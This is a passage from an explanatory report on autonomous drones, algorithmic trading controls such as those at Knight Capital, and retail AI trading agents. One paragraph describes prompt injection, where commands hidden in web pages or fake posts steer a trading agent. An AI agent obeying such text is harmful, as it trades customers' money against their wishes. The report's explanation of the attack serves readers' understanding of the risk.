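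Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence from the investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the minicomputer from the fatal drone was not encrypted. They found terrain images on it for keeping the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognize and attack.

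Nvidia confirmed that photographs the Times took showed its product, but they were of two other drones, which had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Most of this evidence would also fit a less autonomous weapon. A drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no antenna either, and it could use a camera and terrain images only to navigate. Several other types of Russian weapon contain the same computer. The claim that the drone picked its own target therefore depends mainly on the recognition code, which outsiders know only from Ukrainian descriptions. Russia has not confirmed any of it, according to Outlook India. The Ukrainian account is probably right about what the drone was built to do, but its account of the drone's last seconds is inference. The drone may not have recognized a tank before it hit the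 wall.

The crash is also not a clear case of a machine choosing its victims. Human operators had already chosen the gas station, and by the Ukrainian account, the drone missed. If it had worked perfectly, it would have hit a propane tank there and might have killed more people. Local air defense officials say Russia has been aiming its test drones at pumps and tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centers.

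The three Ukrainian examples leave very different amounts to the machine:

| Weapon | What people chose | What the weapon chose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | One particular object | Only its path to that object |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia (Ukrainian account) | One gas station and a type of object | Which object at the station |
| Quadcopters in the 2024 test (maker's account) | An area | Everyone and everything to attack there |

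The Pentagon's directive would class the first as semi-autonomous and the last as autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to place, because someone could argue that the tanks at one station are a specific group of targets an operator selected.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defense minister, said Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks.

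### What camouflage does to recognition

Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's rough estimate, but Matviyuk sells these drones and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting useful mainly in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. All the Ukrainian drone makers the outlet interviewed said an operator makes the final decision to strike.

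Camouflage that hides military vehicles from targeting software can raise the share of attacks that hit the wrong target, because the software still mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones at the same rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose an area has 20 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, and the software wrongly marks 3 percent of the civilian ones as targets. If it recognizes 18 of the military vehicles, 3 of its 21 targets are wrong, or 14 percent. If camouflage cuts the 18 to 8, 3 of 11 are wrong, or 27 percent. An army that sent more drones to make up for the misses would also hit more civilian vehicles.

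### Could machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers do?

Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should one day be required to carry AI. An artillery shell or an unguided bomb hits whatever is there, while a weapon with a camera could detect a school bus and turn away. A machine also has no life to protect, so it could delay firing to confirm the target when a frightened soldier would shoot.

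Soldiers make terrible mistakes too. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, though all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe at least one allied Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without specifying what kind. If a fighter jet was responsible, the mistake was probably a pilot's and not a computer's.

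The case for AI is strongest when the software can only call off a strike that a person has ordered. Even mediocre recognition would then spare some civilians, provided that commanders didn't order more strikes because they trusted the software to stop the bad ones. A weapon that selects its own targets can also make attacks that nobody would have ordered. AI can also improve on an unguided shell much more easily than on a pilot watching live video.

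Good results in testing may not carry over to war, because *p*, like Maven's accuracy, depends on the surroundings. Outlook India notes that civilians may enter an area after launch, or a person's status may change before the weapon strikes. Patriot shot down the Tornado partly because the system's criteria had been written for every missile in the world rather than for that war. Short time limits help because less changes in ten minutes than in a day.

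The enemy will also try to fool the software. Armies already use camouflage and decoys, and fighters could disguise a military truck as something the software ignores. On the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainians found a list of what the drone was looking for, which is what someone would need to build dummies. Every drone with the same software will repeat a mistake until someone updates it. People fall for tricks too, but they don't all fall for the same one, and an officer can warn them by radio.

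Surrender is an especially difficult problem for these weapons. The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot watching a screen can see a man drop his rifle and raise his hands, and can steer away. By their maker's description, the quadcopters in the 2024 test gave nobody a chance to surrender. Developers could train software to recognize raised hands, but people also raise their arms to throw a grenade or shield their faces, and enemy soldiers who learned the signal could fake it. The problem is smaller for weapons that attack only missiles or vehicles, though a tank crew may also want to surrender.

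Better software could in principle answer all these objections, but not the objection that it violates human dignity to kill someone because sensor readings matched a profile, without any person having considered the decision. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either, and that victims would care more about surviving than about how the decision was made. But a person did decide to fire the shell at that place, and others can ask that person why. The dignity objection is strong for weapons that target people and very weak for those that shoot down rockets. If machines were shown to kill far fewer civilians, though, it would be hard to defend a rule against them that led to more civilian deaths. No public test seems to have compared machines and soldiers on the same battlefield targets yet.

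### The American plan for October 2027

The United States is reorganizing its forces around drones and robots. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The project's chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets deadlines of 7 January for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach "initial operational capability".

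Sources disagree on whether Congress must approve the new command. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorization in law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. A Senate committee's defense bill would authorize a similar command with its own budget line.

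"Autonomous" has a broad meaning in these plans. The Army's list of systems to field faster by fiscal year 2028 includes resupply boats and vehicles for breaching obstacles as well as "autonomous fires", and many of these systems need never choose a target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But a software update can turn a drone bought for a pilot to fly into a different weapon, and Small Wars Journal warns that such changes could spread through the force faster than the rules adapt. It also warns that opposing forces could automate in response to each other until their software escalated a fight, the way trading programs can crash a market.

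West and the project's chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, promise to base purchases on results. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale," they wrote in an October letter quoted by MeriTalk. The letter does not say when operational testing will begin. Buying drones on results is sensible if the results include the people and vehicles a weapon hit by mistake. Patriot would have scored at least eight out of nine in 2003 if it were judged only on the enemy missiles it engaged, because that score would leave out its mistakes.

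## How an order reaches the market with no person approving it

People who run a trading program set its limits in advance, much as people who deploy an autonomous weapon do before launch. They decide how much the program may buy, how far from the market price it may trade and how many orders it may send. Nobody looks at individual orders within those limits. Trading firms have worked this way for years, so markets provide an unusually detailed record of what happens when preset limits replace a person's approval.

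### From signal to settlement

Suppose a pension fund's program calculates that a share trading at about $20 is cheap, and generates an order for 100,000. A second program works out how to buy them without driving up the price, usually by cutting the order into hundreds of small ones and spreading them over the day. Traders call the original order the parent order and the pieces child orders. Each child order passes through the pre-trade controls and goes to an exchange.

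The exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of everyone waiting to buy or sell at a stated price. If the cheapest seller is asking $20.01 and the child order offers at least that much, the computer matches the two at once. Otherwise it adds the order to the list. The exchange then reports each trade to the program that sent the order, which subtracts those shares from the number it still has to buy so that it stops when none remain.

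The times below are rough orders of magnitude and vary a lot between firms:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A program reacts to new data and creates an order | About a microsecond (a millionth of a second) at the fastest firms, seconds or longer at slower ones |
| Pre-trade controls check the order | Under a microsecond on specialized chips, up to about a millisecond in ordinary software |
| The order travels to the exchange | A few microseconds inside the exchange's own data center, several milliseconds between distant cities |
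| The exchange matches it with a waiting order | Tens of microseconds to about a millisecond |
| Shares and cash change hands | One business day in the United States |

A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light coming on. In that time, a fast trading firm could send an order, learn the result and respond to it hundreds of times.

### Why nobody approves each order

Splitting a large order into child orders makes approving each one impractical, even for an investor in no hurry. If the pension fund's program sent 2,000 child orders and a trader spent five seconds on each, approving them would take almost three hours. The trader would also learn very little, since each child order is a request to buy 50 shares at about the market price.

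Competition, rather than any decision by a regulator, removed human approval from the work of market makers, firms that make a business of quoting prices. Waiting for approval would be ruinous for them. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $19.99 and sell it at $20.01, earning two cents when it does both. If news makes the share worth $20.10, the firm has to withdraw its offer to sell before someone accepts it. A firm that waited for a person to approve the change would sell at $20.01 and lose nine cents a share, more than it earns from four successful rounds of buying and selling.

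The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, now regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Some firms require a trader to authorize orders before they go out, but according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), this does not exempt them from the rules on algorithmic trading. An order is algorithmic if a computer set its price, timing or quantity, even if a person approved it. Software that only points out an opportunity to a trader falls outside the rules, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

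This is stricter than many of the oversight laws Green studied, under which a nominal human signature can exempt a decision from a ban on automated decisions. A European trading firm gains no such exemption by having someone click "approve", so it has less reason to hire people to do it.

### What automation did to the cost of trading

The usual measure of trading costs is the spread, the gap between the best available buying and selling prices. Someone who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $40 if the spread is four cents.

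The effect of algorithms on spreads is hard to measure, because algorithms may simply prefer shares that are already cheap to trade. In a 2011 paper, the economists Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld addressed this problem by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange began to automatically update its published quotes, which staff had previously updated by hand. This helped algorithms much more than people, and some shares got the new system months before others. By comparing shares that had the system with those still waiting for it, the economists could separate the effect of algorithms from the general trend. More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large companies' shares, though fewer shares were on offer at the best prices. The economists found no clear benefit for small companies. They cautioned that the market had been calm and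 rising at the time, so the results might not hold in a crash.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. The records included failed attempts to trade, so the economists could identify who had lost each race to trade on a price that had just gone out of date. Such races took place about once a minute in a typical large company's shares and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and the economists estimated that a market designed to prevent them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent.

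These findings are compatible, because replacing clerks with computers made trading cheaper, while the race to have the fastest computer offsets part of the saving. Neither study suggests that putting people back would help, and a market can discourage such races without them, for example by matching orders in batches at fixed intervals.

### The limits that replaced the person

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), better known as RTS 6, lists controls that firms must apply before an algorithm's order reaches an exchange. The American equivalent, Rule 15c3-5, also requires a check for duplicate orders. Each control stops some errors and lets others through, as these invented examples show:

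| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An offer of $30 for a share that trades at $20 | Thousands of unwanted orders at $20.01 |
| Maximum order size or value | An order for 5 million shares instead of 5,000 | The same 5 million shares in 50,000 orders of 100 |
| Credit or capital limit | An order that would take a customer with a $1 million limit to $1.2 million | A mistaken trade worth $900,000 |
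| Duplicate-order check | The fifth identical order within a second | Repeated orders that differ slightly in size |
| Message limit | A program that submits and cancels 10,000 orders a second | One very large wrong order |

Most of these controls check a single order or a short burst, so a program that makes many small mistakes can pass them. RTS 6 therefore also requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run. The system shuts down after a preset number of repetitions, and only a designated member of staff may switch it on again, so a person decides whether to restart the system but does not approve each order.

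How well the controls work also depends on who can override them. As at Citigroup, some are hard blocks and others are soft blocks that only warn. A firm may submit a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after its risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorized it. Traders may not get around a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. The Citigroup trader who clicked away 711 warnings might have noticed the mistake if the system had required that.

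### Who must hold the controls

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar electronic venue, including those that let customers send orders through their connection. The broker must apply its own controls even if the customer, such as a hedge fund, already has excellent ones.

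The broker has to keep what the rule calls direct and exclusive control of these checks. If the hedge fund could raise its own credit limit, it would be most tempted to do so when it was losing money, and the broker might have to pay if the fund collapsed. However, the National Law Review reports that SEC staff guidance lets a broker hand specific regulatory checks to a customer if that customer is itself a broker, is better placed to carry them out, and is not trading for its own account. Brokers may also use independent companies' software.

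European rules assign control in almost the same way. A firm that gives clients electronic access to an exchange may use controls built by someone else, even the exchange, but only the firm may set or change the limits, and it remains responsible if the controls fail. A firm that buys an algorithm from a vendor also remains responsible for it. Britain has kept its own version of these rules, known as RTS 6, since leaving the EU.

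The two sets of rules differ more in their detail. The American rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. It leaves most of the design to the broker, who must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. RTS 6 specifies much more, especially about testing:

- Before a firm uses a new or substantially changed algorithm, it must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. It must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange.
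- A person chosen by senior management has to authorize the launch. The firm must first cap the number of instruments, orders and exchanges involved, and the value of the orders.
- Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.
- While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

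A human is on the loop, supervising the algorithm as a whole, but does not approve individual orders. Whether that supervision is enough depends on how much can go wrong before the person acts.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its faulty software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, reconstructs what happened.

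The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code to take part. The code went into SMARS, the router that split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. To activate the new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

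Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function had included a counter that stopped it once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not stop itself if someone switched it on. Like the outdated label on the school in Minab, the fault went unnoticed for years because nothing had yet used it.

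Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

At about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, some early orders caused an internal system to start sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the opening. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

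When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders over and over. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had already been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions, roughly 1,500 a second.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the opening. Their monitoring tool showed positions after the trades had happened, could not block orders and sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so a person had to know a limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. It ran late on busy days. The position was building up in an account that held trades from several sources, which made it harder to trace where the trades came from.

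Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag on incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some investors paid too much and others too little. Knight paid another $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

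### Where a check would have stopped it

A person approving customers' orders would not have prevented the loss, because all 212 parent orders were genuine and a careful reviewer would have passed every one. Knight had automatic checks for erroneous orders, but they came before SMARS, where the error began.

The best place for a control was therefore immediately before orders left the router for the exchanges. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If customers had asked for 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, this check would have blocked the next child order. It would have kept the damage tiny even if Knight did not know that Power Peg existed.

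A limit on the firm's total exposure would have worked more slowly. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The router added an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second that morning, so a working $2 million limit would have tripped almost at once. Even a $200 million limit on unexplained positions would have tripped in about 80 seconds. At the same rate of loss, Knight would then have lost about $14 million instead of $460 million.

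The price collar did little to help. It stopped Knight from trading more than 9.5 percent away from the market price when SMARS received the parent order, but most of the damage came from the number of trades rather than from extreme prices. The collar also did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212. A size limit on individual orders would not have caught the problem either, because the average execution was only about 100 shares.

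The SEC also identified earlier chances to catch the error. A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and someone who read the 97 emails might have fixed it before the opening. These checks would have taken little effort, but each would have caught only this particular mistake. Knight had responded just as narrowly to an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data for live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight took measures to prevent a repeat but did not broadly consider whether its systems could stop erroneous orders from other causes.

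All of the market access rule's requirements had been in force for at least eight months by August 2012, so Knight's failure was partly a failure to comply. Its staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC judged insufficient because a firm can have processes without having adequate controls.

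Even the newer European requirement for an alert within five seconds would not have been enough by itself. Knight's router made an average of more than 7,000 trades every five seconds, and a person would still have had to read the alert and decide what to do. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops in the execution algorithm, which is very close to the check Knight lacked.

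### How well firms apply the controls now

Regulators that have recently examined these controls disagree somewhat about their state. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money and concluded in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Testing was less consistent. Some firms replayed periods of market turmoil to see how an algorithm would behave, while others tried too few scenarios. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's simulations.

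Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA relied mainly on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Such evidence may be unreliable, because Knight's paperwork also described controls that appeared to comply. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) states that the regulator followed up by requiring two firms to attest that they were making improvements.

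The evidence from the United States is less favorable. FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that supervises American brokers under the SEC, describes firms that set limits too high for their business or could not explain how they had chosen them. Some exempted certain types of order from their price checks. Others let an exchange set their limits, which gives up the exclusive control that the rule requires. Firms also lacked proper procedures for raising a limit during the day and restoring it afterward. Citigroup made a similar mistake when it loosened a control during the pandemic and never reviewed it.

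FINRA does not report how common these failures are, so its list does not contradict the FCA's more positive assessment. ESMA's findings fall between the two. After the crash that followed Citigroup's order, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had built these controls into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust.

If a program keeps buying, it pushes up the price, and a price collar based on the latest price rises too. Each order may be within 5 percent of the market even after the price has risen by 30 percent. FINRA suggests measuring later child orders against the price at the time of the first one, so that the firm can see their combined effect.

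### Whether the controls suit models that learn

A price collar works the same way whether an order comes from a neural network, a simple formula or a typing mistake. Existing controls against the kind of runaway trading that sank Knight should therefore work quite well for machine learning too. ESMA largely takes this approach. It acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it specifically addresses AI, and applies the existing rules to AI through non-binding guidance.

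ESMA says some firms use AI to produce trading signals and a conventional algorithm to turn them into orders, often with no person in between. It wants firms to set their limits for the full range of possible signals, including those from models that may respond differently to the same input. For example, a firm whose model has only ever signalled purchases of 10,000 shares at a time would still need to plan for a signal to buy a million.

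Testing is a harder problem because a model that retrains every night may behave differently each morning, whereas a fixed program stays the same until somebody edits it. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. If weekly retraining made a model's orders 1 percent larger each time, they would be 68 percent larger after a year, even though no single increase looked worth investigating. A firm could guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, instead of with last week's.

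The required stress test shows that a system can process twice its highest message traffic of the past six months, but a model that processes every message on time can still make bad trading decisions in a market unlike any in its training data. Replaying an old crash helps test for this, although the other traders in the replay cannot react to what the model does.

ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. This may be optimistic, since the FCA found that compliance staff at some firms had too little technical knowledge to challenge their firms' existing trading algorithms. The EU's AI Act could bring stricter obligations, but its list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year, does not currently include algorithmic trading.

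The American regulator FINRA thinks autonomous AI agents may require new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Tuhin Kanta Pandey, the chairman of India's market regulator, argued in The Hans India's *From institutions to algorithms* that regulation must move from supervising institutions to supervising systems and technology.

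The biggest gap is in controlling how different firms' trading systems interact. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning in November from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity. Pre-trade controls offer little protection against these risks. If 50 firms' models react to the same news by each selling $20 million of a share, the market has to absorb $1 billion of sales even though every firm is within its limits. Models that learned to keep spreads wide would not breach a price collar or a size limit either. A broker sees only the orders that pass through its own systems, so detecting such patterns falls mainly to exchanges and regulators, who can compare orders from many firms.

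## AI agents that trade on a customer's general instruction

The programs at Knight Capital and other professional firms follow strategies that someone wrote in advance. Since 2026, retail customers have been able to have a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT trade for them. The customer writes a mandate, a general instruction with some limits, and the model works out what to buy or sell. People are further removed from individual trades than in professional trading, because nobody has to write down the strategy.

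### From a rule to a mandate

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American broker, gives examples of requests customers can make. In one, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock with the made-up ticker ROAR every time its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day. The customer has chosen the stock, the amount and the trigger. In another, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves all three choices to the model.

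An agent is a language model that uses outside tools to work through a task step by step. It usually reaches the broker through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 for connecting models to other services. Given the supply-chain mandate, an agent might look up the account's balance, search the news, draft a list of companies and decide how to divide the money. It then sends the broker an order, which goes through the same pre-trade controls as any other order. The agent reads the result and uses it to plan its next step.

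Even the simple instruction is ambiguous. A 2 percent fall "in a day" could be measured from yesterday's close or from today's high. If the price drops, recovers a little and drops again, "every time" could mean one purchase or two. A programmer has to choose between these meanings when writing the code, and the program then applies the same choice every day, whereas a language model chooses as it runs and may choose differently from one day to the next. The customer may never learn that the instruction was ambiguous.

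Strangers can influence the trades of a model that reads the news. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides a command in a web page or a post, and the model follows it as if it came from the customer. Attackers may not need a hidden command, because a batch of fake posts about a small company could mislead an agent that trades on social media sentiment. Each order the agent sent would still be normal in size and close to the market price.

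### Who approves what

Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, reports that at least ten retail brokers and trading platforms connected AI agents to live customer accounts between January and June 2026. Such products barely existed a year earlier. The descriptions published by Interactive Brokers (2026), Scalable Capital (2026), Moomoo and Coinbase, along with Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* and eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade*, show how much the approval step varies:

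| Firm | Who approves a trade | What the agent can trade with |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | The customer, every time | The customer's existing account |
| Scalable Capital | The customer, before execution | The customer's existing account |
| Robinhood | The customer by default, but the customer can switch this off | A separate account |
| Moomoo | The customer has final authority, but the agent can respond without constant oversight | Simulated money by default, then a live account |
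| Coinbase | The agent acts within permissions the customer sets | A separate portfolio or the main account |
| eToro | The agent trades by itself | A separate portfolio of at least $200 |

An approval step built into the broker's software is stronger than one that depends on what the customer told the model, because a model can misread an instruction or lose track of it. At Interactive Brokers, the agent's proposal waits in a special tab until the customer submits it as an order, so the agent cannot skip that step. Robinhood's help page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood seems to have become stricter, however. Its launch statement promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate" (Robinhood, 2026), whereas its product page now lists approvals as on by default.

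More than 150,000 Robinhood customers have opened agent accounts since the launch in May, according to a Mondaq article on employee shares. That is about half a percent of the broker's 27.4 million funded customers. The number who have kept approvals on is not public. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which will let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule. Customers who want an agent to trade while they are at work have a reason to switch approvals off. Those who leave them on may start clicking through the prompts, as the Citigroup trader did with the warnings.

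Even when trades don't require approval, a Robinhood customer gets a notification after each one and can disconnect the agent with a tap. This keeps the customer on the loop only while they are looking at their phone, so a customer who is asleep is out of the loop.

The separate account is probably the more dependable safeguard, since an agent that can only buy ordinary shares with $500 cannot lose more than $500. Chmiel also reports that none of the ten launches let an agent deposit or withdraw a customer's money. Coinbase's product, released days after that count, lets agents make payments as well as trade. At launch, customers could connect their main account or a separate portfolio, and Coinbase was still promising limits on trade size and spending "soon". Coinbase compared the arrangement to giving someone a gift card instead of a bank account, which fitted only customers who chose a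 separate portfolio.

A separate account limits losses less reliably once the agent can trade options, because some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, as Robinhood warns. It also does little for privacy, because a Robinhood agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, even though it can trade in only one. An agent can also waste a small budget without making any big mistake. If it replaced its whole portfolio every trading day at an assumed cost of 0.1 percent each time, it would lose about 22 percent in a year on costs alone.

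### A sale that nobody typed

The Mondaq article describes a British example in which it is hard to say who decided to trade. An executive tells an agent to keep shares in the executive's employer below 25 percent of a £1 million portfolio. The shares are worth £250,000, which is at the limit. The executive then moves £200,000 of cash into an account that the agent does not monitor. This shrinks the portfolio to £800,000, so the shares make up 31 percent of it and the agent sells. If the proceeds stay in the portfolio, the agent has to sell £50,000 of shares to get back to 25 percent.

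The executive may have moved the cash for an unrelated reason, such as buying a house. But suppose the executive has learned that next week's results will be much worse than the market expects, and moves the cash to trigger the sale. Under the UK Market Abuse Regulation, this may still be insider dealing, even though the agent was following an old instruction and nobody gave it a new order to sell, because the executive used inside information to bring about the trade. The executive could also choose the size of the sale, since with these numbers the agent sells £25 of shares for every £100 of cash moved out.

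A conventional trading plan based on a formula would have the same weakness, as Mondaq acknowledges. But an investigator can redo the formula's calculation and show that the transfer caused the sale. That is much harder if the agent's mandate is to manage the executive's exposure to the employer "prudently", taking taxes and the need for cash into account. If the executive mentions that a large bill is coming and the agent then sells some shares, an investigator would have to reconstruct how the model weighed the remark against everything else to prove that it caused the sale.

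Inside information could also reach the agent without the executive doing anything. A finance chief's AI assistant at work may be able to read board papers and forecasts. If it shares memory, logins or stored files with the agent that manages the finance chief's own money, that information could influence a trade that nobody intended. Mondaq warns that using two different AI products does not prevent this if they draw on the same data.

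The American lawyer Joseph Hall writes in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* (2026) that securities laws often assume an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. That description fits an executive who moved cash well enough, but it doesn't fit a finance chief whose assistant leaked a forecast.

### A tip that emptied a wallet

The best-documented error by a trading agent involved cryptocurrency and happened outside the retail brokers' products. In February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000, a social media account and access to trading tools. According to ForkLog, its task was to turn the money into $1 million. Pash's own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, describes an even looser mandate to be itself and have fun. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency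 in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens at a time and sending them to people who begged for money online. Then a software error made its conversation impossible to load, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read the old conversation's logs and resumed the giveaways, but did not learn that the wallet already held 52 million tokens.

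When a user asked for about $300 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about that much. It checked the balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

ForkLog values the transfer at about $250,000, and Pash at about $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. These are paper values, and few buyers were available for so many tokens at once. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) puts the value realized closer to $40,000.

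BlockEden.xyz also mentions the possibility that the agent confused 52,439 tokens with 52.4 million. Pash's explanation is more convincing because a misplaced decimal point would have emptied the wallet only by coincidence.

A fixed limit of, say, $1,000 per transfer would have prevented the loss under either explanation. This exact accident could not happen at most brokers, because the agent cannot send a customer's assets to strangers. But a similar mistake could lead an agent to sell a customer's entire holding in a company instead of only the shares it had bought that morning. Pre-trade controls would probably let that order through, because its size and price would look normal.

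Errors at the retail brokers are less well documented. Three people who trade with agents told the Wall Street Journal that they had suffered no major losses and that no agent had gone rogue. Three willing interviewees can't show how common errors are, and a customer may not recognize an error. If an agent misreads a vague instruction and the stock it buys rises, the customer is unlikely to complain.

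### What language models choose to buy

*The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the Journal's report, also describes a working paper distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, for which researchers asked AI models to build a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios, highly valued stocks and the companies that appeared most often in the media. Their choices did not seem to perform better than passive benchmarks. Models learn largely from text, so they may well favor companies that people write about a lot.

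Instructions can change this behavior considerably. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira put language models into a simulated stock market and told them to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers, and the models kept to those roles consistently. This is reassuring for a customer with a sensible mandate, but an agent that follows a bad strategy just as consistently will lose money. Lopez-Lira also warned that similar prompts could make many agents behave alike.

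### Why many agents might sell together

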